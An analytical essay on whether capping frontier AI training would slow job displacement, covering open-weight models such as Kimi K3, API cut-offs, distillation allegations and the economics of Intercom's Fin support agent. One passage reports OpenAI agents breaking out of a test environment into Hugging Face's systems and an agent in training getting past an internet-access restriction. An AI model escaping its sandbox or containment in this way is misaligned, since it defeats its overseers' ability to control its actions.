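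A lag of four to six months seems about right for well-specified office tasks that resemble public tests. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide for work that is long, unusual or hard to grade, and even they may understate the lag.

### Models that companies have not released

Nearly all these estimates count from a model's release, when its developer may already have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues say that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also estimate that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, a closely related model. An open model that matched Fable 5 six months after its release would therefore arrive nearly ten months after Mythos finished training.

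Scaling01 suspects that American companies have been holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about cyber and weapons risks. The estimates for Kimi K3 compare it with models it had roughly matched, so they don't show how long it will take to match the best one in existence. Scaling01 projected from the trends that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, about 9 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

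The lag from release to release matters more for most workers, because a model that only its developer can use does not replace staff at an insurance company. But unreleased models weaken the case for a training cap. Developers could keep releasing models they had already trained, so the abilities available to employers could keep rising for some time after training stopped.

### Why nobody can recall a release

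Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Willison (2026) noted on 27 July that seven companies were already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different hosts. All seven can run the model without Moonshot's computers.

The weights are ordinary files. A user other than Moonshot AI has a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, consisting of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each and Moonshot's model card. The whole copy is about 1.6 terabytes and would fit on one hard drive. If Moonshot deleted its own download page, the existing copies would not be affected.

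Running the model is harder than storing it because it needs far more memory than a personal computer has. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough, and Dell lists one of its servers as compatible. Cutting off the supply of Nvidia chips would not necessarily stop people from running models like this. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's.

Governments and developers still have some control over commercial use. Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. A government could restrict use, though not training, by ordering cloud companies to stop hosting a model and forbidding its own contractors to use it. That would probably drive the model out of most large firms, and small firms might struggle to run it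 themselves.

People can also improve the copies. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes adapting all of Kimi K3's parameters and using it as the base for a programming agent. Feng and Bertoncini work at Applied Compute, which sells tools for training models further, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. But it shows that others can make Kimi K3 better at a particular job without Moonshot's involvement. Moonshot has made such work easier by also publishing some of its own software, including tools for running agents at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

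### Who uses them at work

American companies were using Chinese models before Kimi K3. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for what its chief technology officer calls "lower-level work." Thinking Machines, an AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its model Inkling.

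Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which specialises in running open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison is loose because the dates differ and tokens measure the amount of text, not useful work.

Hosts also make up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch because it could not serve everyone. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an expert named Chan points out that publishing the weights lets a developer reach customers through computers other companies have already paid for.

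The models have become strong enough for much office work. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 compares it with Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, on tests including those below. The first score is a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, professional assignments | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,510 |
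| OfficeQA Pro, questions about a large set of documents | 63.3 | 69.9 | 41.4 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 31.3 |
| Finance Agent | 54.4 | 56.3 | 49.7 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 61-point deficit means judges would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 41% of the time. An employer who finds Fable 5 good enough for an assignment has a fair chance of finding Kimi K3 good enough too. Some of these tests are public, so the real difference may be larger.

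We can't tell from any of this how many people have lost work. DoorDash, for example, may have moved tasks to Kimi from a more expensive model rather than from a person.

### Would the followers stall if the frontier stopped?

A supporter of a cap could reply that open models have kept up only because they had frontier models to follow. On this view, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped training stronger models, open models would catch up with the best existing one and then stop improving.

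There is a lot of evidence that followers benefit from the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier company makes a breakthrough, and others work out how and reproduce it. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview this way. Scaling01 notes that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier when someone else has shown which direction works. Followers also train on the outputs of stronger models. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* concludes that copying from Claude is clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

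The developers also report many improvements of their own. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model matches V4-Pro's while using at most 16 billion active parameters per token instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as a better design. Moonshot says Kimi K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as Kimi K2's. These are the companies' own measurements, but anyone with enough hardware can test the published models.

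Followers also don't always need a stronger model as a teacher. To make V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions, partly by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot did something similar with nine teacher models of its own. The article also traces several of Kimi K3's components to methods that DeepSeek had published, some of which Moonshot improved. The two companies could keep learning from each other if American companies stopped training frontier models.

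Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how fast open models might improve without larger training runs. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142 on Epoch's index and took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 146 and took 4.2 × 10^24, a gain of about 4 points in six months with almost the same compute. At that pace, open models would close a gap of 8 points in about a year and then surpass the last frontier model. However, the margins of error for the two scores overlap, and DeepSeek made this progress while it had leaders to learn from. Progress would probably be slower without them.

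The level of the cap also affects how much further the followers could go. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would let DeepSeek use ten times the compute it used for V4-Pro, and would probably let Moonshot use about five times what it used for Kimi K3. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot might have to train a smaller model next time.

A lack of hardware would stop few companies from reaching the lower limit. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Fewer than 2,000 B200s running at the same speed could reach 10^25 FLOP in 70 days.

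Moonshot's analysis gives a reason to expect that a low cap would hold followers back. According to genaiassembling's summary, open-model developers had been improving their post-training while keeping their base models roughly the same size. Moonshot expected this approach to bring diminishing gains and leave open models further behind the strongest closed ones, so it made Kimi K3 much larger. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that MiniMax, another Chinese company, was also developing a very large model, with 2.7 trillion parameters. A cap that applied in both China and the United States would eventually stop this growth, but one that applied only to American companies would let Chinese developers overtake them.

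Open models may also slow frontier AI development even without a cap on training. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, argues that they discourage investment in AI, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. OpenAI has an interest in that argument because it competes with these models on price. But if Ball is right, cheap open models could reduce the money available to develop new abilities while spreading existing ones to more employers.

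The followers would therefore be unlikely to stall at the last frontier level, at least under a cap of 10^26. They would be much less certain to produce the next big advance. Reasoning models and the first reliable agents both came from frontier companies, and the followers have mostly made such advances cheaper. If AI needs another breakthrough of that size to do some kinds of work, a cap on the leaders could protect those jobs for years. It would do little for people whose work resembles the assignments that Kimi K3 can already complete.

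## API access: cut-offs, copying and training pauses

Moonshot AI cannot recall Kimi K3 from the people who downloaded it, but a company that sells API access can cut a customer off at once. OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, and Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies in 2025. Both companies kept training new models. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training while customers kept using the models it had already released.

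### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

In June 2024, developers in China posted screenshots of a notice from OpenAI. The company had detected API traffic from an unsupported region and would block it from 9 July, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, but it had enforced the restriction lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, which cites the Chinese newspaper Securities Times.

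The cut-off affected office work. *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China* (Brandom, 2024) describes developers using the API for apps that filled out forms and flagged problems in internal data. Employers elsewhere pay people to do both tasks, so the cut-off is a rough test of whether closing an API can stop AI from replacing people at such work.

Chinese AI companies offered replacements almost immediately. Baidu launched its programme on 25 June, two weeks before the cut-off, and nearly ten other developers announced discounted migration services, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Some of the offers were generous:

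- Baidu gave former OpenAI users 50 million free tokens for its Ernie model, plus more to match their OpenAI credits.
- Alibaba Cloud gave 22 million free tokens for Qwen-plus.
- Zhipu AI gave 50 million free tokens for GLM-4, its competitor to GPT-4, and 100 million for the cheaper GLM-4-Air.

If a long contract takes 10,000 tokens to read and summarise, Zhipu's offer would cover 15,000 contracts. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* reported on the day of the announcements that other companies had promised free migration.

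These offers don't show how many customers moved or how well the new models did the work. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quoted industry insiders who expected most companies to suffer little. The newspaper had an obvious reason to play down an American restriction, but the insiders also pointed out that companies could still buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft or other providers outside China. A developer that closes its own API may therefore not cut off all access to its models.

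For tasks such as filling out forms, the withdrawal probably caused little more than a few weeks of testing and rewriting. It would have been more disruptive for products that depended on abilities only GPT-4 had.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) closed that route. The new rule covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. For example, a Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company would lose access.

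Anthropic cited security concerns. It argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that these companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies the ban could affect. All three develop their own language models, so their staff could switch to those immediately, though programmers may have found them worse than Claude. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how losing access would affect ordinary employers, who would have to find a new supplier.

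Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms shows that an API provider will turn away paying customers for a reason it considers important enough. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions. The ban also shows that a provider can enforce a rule about who its customers are, at least against companies that don't hide their ownership.

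### How distillation works

A customer can also use an API to build a competing model by distillation. When the stronger model, the teacher, belongs to someone else and sits behind an API, the customer trains the weaker one, the student, roughly like this:

1. The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as programming problems or office assignments.
2. The teacher answers them. For agent work, an answer is a record of every step, including each use of a tool and what came back.
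3. The developer throws out bad answers. Software can run code against tests or compare a calculation with a known result, and another model can grade prose.
4. The student trains on the answers that remain, learning to predict each token the teacher wrote from the prompt and the tokens before it.
5. The developer tests the student, finds what it still does badly and collects more examples of that.

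In the fourth step, training reduces this quantity, averaged over all the tokens in the teacher's answers:

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student assigns a 20% probability to the teacher's next token, the loss is 1.61. When training raises that probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22.

A company can distil its own model more effectively than an API customer can, because it can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, while customers usually get only the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that frontier developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

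A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can still do workers' tasks after the teacher's API has closed. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, nobody can withdraw that ability from employers.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives the breakdown:

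| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What they concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, use of tools, programming |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, coordinating tools |

The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Both accusers compete with these companies, have an interest in tighter restrictions on them, and are the only ones with the account records.

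In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. That response concerns an older model and does not settle the claims about Claude.

Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. That seems right, but it does not show how much copying helped. The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the developers could do that.

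MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the alleged exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%, but DeepSeek has produced more of the strongest open-weight models. This suggests that the number of exchanges does not determine how good a model becomes. The counts are limited evidence of how much copying helps, though, because a small set of well-chosen answers may be worth more than a large one, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had found.

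The amount of text is also small compared with the data used in a model's main training run. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, probably an overestimate, they would total 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Copied answers on that scale could not have supplied most of the model's knowledge, but they could have made a large difference in post-training, which uses far less data.

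A training cap would hardly touch this. Training a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters on those 34 billion tokens takes:

6 × 32 billion × 34 billion = about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about one fifteen-hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. To slow the followers as well as the leaders, a government would also have to restrict access to the leaders' models. Even then, developers could use open-weight models as teachers, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

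A provider that sells access to a model cannot completely rule out copying, because customers can use the model's answers to train their own. It can look for suspicious customers or keep its strongest model to itself. Withholding the model would protect more work than a ban on distillation, because employers could not use it either, but the provider would lose the revenue that pays for the model.

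### What OpenAI stopped in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have dangerous cyber abilities. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had slowed down. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and contacted a public chatbot.

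| | First pause, announced 18 August | Second pause, 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | First the affected training run, then all training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models |
| What stayed stopped afterwards | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many internal uses of Astra | The affected run, which OpenAI planned to replace with a new one |
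| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on products for customers | ChatGPT and the public API |

In the first case, OpenAI said that work on customer-facing products continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It did pause some inference straight after the break-in, but only in its research clusters, where models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

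The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Read literally, that could include a customer's agent working through a set of accounts. But *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says the pause applied only to internal research and did not affect ChatGPT or the public API. The article does not attribute this to OpenAI.

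OpenAI's behaviour supports this. On 29 September, two days before training resumed, the company made more than 20 announcements at its annual developer conference, according to its *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026). *OpenAI年度发布会実録* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes several that matter for office work. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra's ability at a fifth of the price, and a new service ran Astra up to eight times faster. OpenAI also introduced "specialist dots", agents that a company can set up for accounting, marketing and legal roles.

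An accounting firm could therefore buy more AI labour near the end of the training pause than before it began, some of it more cheaply. OpenAI was selling work that earlier training had made possible.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after tightening its security. The company expects to pause again as AI develops, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

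The pauses show that a large developer can stop training its strongest models without interrupting service. The first lasted two weeks and the second at most eleven days, far too short to affect how many people employers hired or to leave OpenAI with nothing new to sell. OpenAI also chose their scope. A cap lasting years might eventually leave it with no better models to release, and it could then put more of its chips and staff into making the existing ones cheaper.

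The wording of the September pause also shows why a law would need to specify where a ban applies. A ban on tool-using inference would immediately shut down many workplace agents if it covered released models, but none of them if it applied only inside a laboratory.

### What a provider could do about jobs

An API provider could forbid customers in its terms to use its models to replace staff. Enforcing this would be much harder than enforcing Anthropic's ownership rule. A provider can see a request to reconcile two ledgers, but it can't tell whether the request comes from an accountant or from a firm that has just dismissed its accountant. It could ask large customers to report staffing changes, but they would have little reason to admit that AI caused them.

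Refusing whole categories of work would be easier to enforce. A provider could, for example, train its models to decline to translate contracts or prepare tax returns. But this would also take the tool away from translators and accountants who use it, and from people who can't afford to hire one.

Some usage terms already require human involvement in certain work. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, and required human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and employment. These rules are there to protect the people who receive the advice. They may also preserve some work for lawyers and doctors, though perhaps not much, since one lawyer could check drafts that ten used to write.

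Pricing is the most direct lever. An employer who cares only about cost will be indifferent between a person and a model at this price:

price per million tokens = (wage × hours saved) ÷ millions of tokens used

Suppose a worker paid $40 an hour takes one hour to do a task, and a model needs 100,000 tokens to do it. The model and the worker cost the same when the price is $400 per million tokens, several times what GPT-4 cost at launch. If someone has to spend half an hour checking the result, the model saves only half an hour of work, and the break-even price falls to $200. A provider would have to raise its prices enormously to protect this worker, and its customers would leave for a competitor or an open-weight model long before prices reached that level. Competing providers that agreed to raise prices together would risk breaking antitrust law.

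A provider could instead charge more for particular kinds of work, now that OpenAI sells agents by role. But a profit-maximising provider would want to price an accounting agent somewhat below an accountant's salary, so that it keeps more of the savings while the employer still has a reason to replace the accountant.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling these agents. Its June 2026 public policy agenda places the effects on workers under "AI resilience in a changing world", alongside education and AI literacy (OpenAI, 2026). That heading suggests helping people to adapt, which OpenAI could do while selling as much AI labour as employers will buy.

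Wrappers further weaken any one provider's restrictions. A wrapper's maker can switch models and keep the data, instructions and software it has added. Many competing APIs accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so it can often redirect requests by changing a few lines of code. It then has to run a set of past tasks through the new model, compare the results and adjust the instructions. Some wrappers send each request to whichever model is cheapest or most suitable, and can drop a provider without their users noticing. A company with enough data can also train its own model, as the customer service firm Intercom did.

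Switching is harder when only one model is good enough for a task. By refusing that task, the model's provider could delay AI's replacement of workers on it until another developer caught up, which has recently taken open-weight developers between three and ten months. A training cap could lengthen that delay if it slowed the followers. However, every company with a model at that level would have to refuse, and the first to accept the work would gain all the customers the others had turned away.

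## Customer service: specialised systems built on open models

Intercom sells customer service software, including an AI agent called Fin that answers questions by chat, email and phone and passes the ones it can't answer to a person. Fin began in March 2023 as a wrapper around GPT-4. In 2024 it moved to Anthropic's Claude and resolved 51% of conversations on average, according to Intercom's *Fin 2*. In March 2026 Intercom switched to Apex 1.0, a model it made by post-training an open-weight one. In Intercom's own benchmarks, reported by VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of conversations, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

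The rise from 51% to 73.1% somewhat overstates Fin's progress, because 51% is an average across customers and 73.1% is a benchmark result. The customer average was 67% in March 2026. It had reached 76% by September, when Salesforce completed its purchase of Intercom, by then renamed Fin (Salesforce, 2026).

Apex also costs about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model. A company that had never trained a frontier model could therefore slightly outperform frontier models at one job, and a training cap would probably not have stopped it. Intercom won't name the base model and says only that it has hundreds of billions of parameters. A model of that size can be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 were, though Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it.

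### How Fin answers a question

Fin is a chain of models, and most of them are small.

| Step | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the customer's problem | Post-trained Qwen | 14 billion |
| Find 40 passages that might help | Post-trained Snowflake Arctic 2 | 568 million |
| Put the passages in order of relevance | Built on ModernBERT-large | 395 million |
| Write the answer, or decide that a person is needed | Apex | Hundreds of billions |
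| Work out whether the customer was satisfied | Built on ModernBERT-large | 395 million |

Customers describe their problems in different ways, so the first model turns the conversation into a short query, such as "How do I reset my password?" Intercom used to pay for a GPT model to do this. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, told the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that this step may have cost a quarter of a million dollars a month. Intercom then post-trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to do it and saved almost all of that money.

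The next step is retrieval. Fin has to answer from the help articles of the business using it, which a general model may never have been trained on. A retrieval model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the query and picks the 40 passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's.

Intercom improved this model by training it on about two million real queries, as Patel (2025) describes in *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin*. Each training example paired a query with one passage that helped answer it and four that didn't. The loss has the same form as in distillation, but here it depends on the probability the model gives to the helpful passage. That probability is 20% if the model scores all five passages as equally similar to the query, and training pushes it towards 100%.

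Patel tested the result on about 3,000 queries, counting a success only if the model ranked every relevant passage above every irrelevant one. On English queries, the success rate rose from 45% to 74%. A larger commercial model, Voyage-large-3, scored 55%. The rate also rose for businesses whose data Intercom hadn't trained on, from 41% to 65%, compared with 51% for Voyage.

Retrieval is fast but crude, because the model embeds each passage without knowing what the customer will ask. The re-ranking model reads the query and a passage together and gives the passage a score. To train it, Intercom had a large language model sort the 40 passages for each of 400,000 queries. For every pair of passages, training then reduced this:

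loss = ln(1 + e^(score of the worse passage − score of the better one))

The loss is 0.13 if the better passage scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In a live test on 1.5 million conversations, the new model raised Fin's resolution rate compared with the commercial re-ranker it replaced and cut the cost of re-ranking by 80%. *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) does not disclose the size of the increase in resolution rate.

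Both small models learned partly from a large model's judgements, a narrow kind of distillation that a training cap would still have allowed.

### What post-training adds

The answering model receives the best passages along with the business's policies. Intercom used to rent this model from a frontier company, then trained its own, Apex, on past support conversations.

Reid described Intercom's general training method shortly before the company announced Apex. Developers first train the model to imitate good examples. For harder tasks they add reinforcement learning, with a second model estimating whether each answer would have solved the customer's problem. Other checks cover style, such as the answer's length and whether it has too many bullet points. Intercom then tests the best-scoring versions live against the current model, because it has found that even careful offline tests can be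 wrong.

This training lets Intercom control details such as when Fin should hand a conversation to a person. Developers had previously handled special cases by adding instructions to the prompt. Reid said a prompt could end up overloaded with 50 of these instructions, whereas post-training could build them into the model.

Intercom has not said what Apex cost to train. Thomson Reuters, which sells information services to lawyers and accountants, gives figures for a similar project that began with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The final training run for its larger model took three weeks and under $450,000 of computing. If an hour on one chip costs $2 and delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that budget buys:

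225,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = about 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. A cap on large training runs would not affect work on this scale unless it also restricted post-training, as MIRI's draft treaty would. But the final run was a small part of the cost. Thomson Reuters put total development at about $40 million, mostly for reusable research and engineering. Most employers could not afford that, but they can buy the finished product. In April 2026 Intercom also opened its models to companies that want to build their own agents (*Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*).

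### How much of the improvement came from outside the main model

Reid said that Fin's resolution rate had risen from about 30% at launch (VentureBeat gives 23%) to nearly 70%, and that the "vast majority" of the gain came from the systems around the main answering model. Reid described the gains as a percentage point here and there across 10 or 15 parts of the system. Reid was speaking before Intercom announced Apex, so the answering model was still rented.

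The benchmark results fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus, resolved 69.6% of conversations, so the gap between the best and worst of the four models was 3.5 points, much smaller than the total rise since 2023. But all four models were recent, and Intercom hasn't published the obvious test, which would be to run the 2024 Claude model in the 2026 version of Fin. The system's parts also depend on each other, since a weak answering model might make poor use of the better passages that retrieval now finds.

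Fin needed better general models at the start. Reid recalled that GPT-3.5 made up too many answers and GPT-4 was the first model Intercom could reliably restrict to a business's own documents. A training cap in 2022 might have prevented Fin from becoming a useful product. By early 2026, Reid thought models were becoming intelligent enough for this core task. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* argued that frontier models were more intelligent than customer service required.

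Base models still make some difference. Fin says Apex 2.0 combines a stronger base model with new training data and gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, but Fin doesn't separate the effect of the base model from that of the data. Intercom has also trained a version of Apex for tasks with several steps, such as a refund, which may require an agent to find the order, check the policy and issue the payment. Reid thought frontier models were still improving at such tasks.

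Eloundou, Manning and colleagues anticipated the importance of surrounding software in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), written when GPT-4 was new. They asked whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each task in American occupations without lowering its quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged that a language model alone could do this for about 15% of tasks, and that software built around the model would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. In customer service, for example, a model can write a polite reply to someone whose parcel is late, but it needs a connection to the order system to find out where the parcel is.

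These were predictions about time saved, and they don't separate tasks AI would take over from tasks it would help people do. Still, they suggest that software developers could have more than tripled the range of work GPT-4 affected, even if it had been the last frontier model.

### What an employer saves

In ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026), an inbound call costs an average of $7.20, which is 23% more than a web chat. A chat therefore costs about $5.85. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. For 100 chats, the simplest calculation is:

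saving = number resolved × ($5.85 − $0.99)

| Resolution rate | Paid to Intercom | Cost of people | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $585 | $585 | – |
| 51% (average in 2024) | $50 | $287 | $337 | $248 |
| 67% (average in March 2026) | $66 | $193 | $259 | $326 |
| 73% (Apex 1.0 in the benchmark) | $72 | $158 | $230 | $355 |

If Fin had stayed at its 2024 level, an employer would still have saved 70% as much as with Apex at a 73% resolution rate, or 76% as much as at the March 2026 average. These percentages don't depend on what a person costs, because every resolved chat saves the same amount.

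The size of the saving depends on what the employer pays for each contact that a person handles. Gartner, a research company that advises many large employers, gives a median of $13.50 in *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024). With that median and the 2024 rate, Fin would save $638 per 100 contacts. An employer whose offshore staff cost $3 per contact would save $103 per 100.

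This calculation is too favourable to Fin in three ways. First, the chats left for people are probably the hardest. Suppose the last 27 cost 50% more than the average, the 22 that Fin became able to resolve after 2024 cost the average, and the easiest 51 cost $4.30 each, which keeps the total at $585.

Second, Fin counts some chats as resolved that aren't. *Was that helpful?* (Ribeiro, 2025) explains that Intercom assumes success if a customer leaves without giving feedback or reaching a person. Customers explicitly confirm only a minority of resolutions. On the podcast, Reid said Intercom checks that confirmed resolutions don't fall when total resolutions rise, to avoid building a machine that merely gets rid of customers. But some customers who leave silently will get in touch again later. Suppose a person then has to handle 10% of the resolved chats, at the average cost.

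Third, someone has to keep the help articles up to date and check Fin's answers. If this takes one employee costing $6,000 a month and the business gets 10,000 chats a month, it adds $60 per 100 chats.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Saving at 51% | Saving at 73% | Share kept if Fin had stayed at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chat costs $5.85 | $248 | $355 | 70% |
| The chats left for people are harder | $169 | $276 | 61% |
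| 10% of resolved chats come back | $139 | $233 | 60% |
| One employee oversees Fin | $79 | $173 | 46% |

The last three rows use invented numbers, but they show that the later improvements could matter more than the simple calculation suggests, because a business with a fixed cost for oversight needs a certain resolution rate to break even. A business with only 2,000 chats a month would pay $300 per 100 chats for a full-time overseer and lose money even at a 73% resolution rate. Small employers would need to make oversight a minor part of somebody's job.

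However, a cap on frontier training wouldn't have kept Fin at 51%, because Intercom could still have improved its retrieval and post-training. If half of the rise from 51% to 67% had still happened, Fin would have reached 59%. In the simplest calculation, employers would then have kept 88% of the saving available in March 2026.

Higher prices could protect more work than a cap of this kind. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop subsidising their customers, and harder cases to use more tokens. At $3, Fin would still be cheaper than an American employee at $5.85, but the saving would fall by about 40%. The forecast may be too high, because prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen steeply and Intercom has saved a lot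 by moving to smaller models.

### AI that helps support agents

The same kind of software can leave a person in charge of the conversation. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an early example in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data on 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. During customer chats, the tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare how work changed for agents who had the tool and for those who didn't have it yet.

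Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about twice that, while the best agents gained only a little speed and their quality fell slightly. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The developers had trained the tool on past conversations and their outcomes, and the researchers think its suggestions passed on the best agents' habits to newer ones. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often.

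The study covers one company, which did not randomly assign who got the tool first. But it had detailed records from before and after, and the result is much better evidence of AI's effect on customer support work than a vendor's success rate. The tool relied on a language model at least a generation older than GPT-4, so even a very early cap would have left employers with this benefit.

The researchers measured each agent's output, not how many agents the company employed. If each agent resolves 15% more problems per hour, a company needs 13% fewer hours of work to resolve the same number of problems. It could cut staff, let customers ask for more help, or shorten the queue.

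An AI agent such as Fin answers the easy questions itself and leaves the difficult ones to people. New employees often learn on the easy questions, so automation may hurt the least experienced workers most, even though they gained the most from AI assistance.

### What happened to staff

Salesforce made one of the largest cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations, according to Customer Experience Dive. Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of employees into other departments. The company sells AI agents for customer service, so it had a reason to advertise how much work they could do. But the cut was real, and it came more than six months before Apex.

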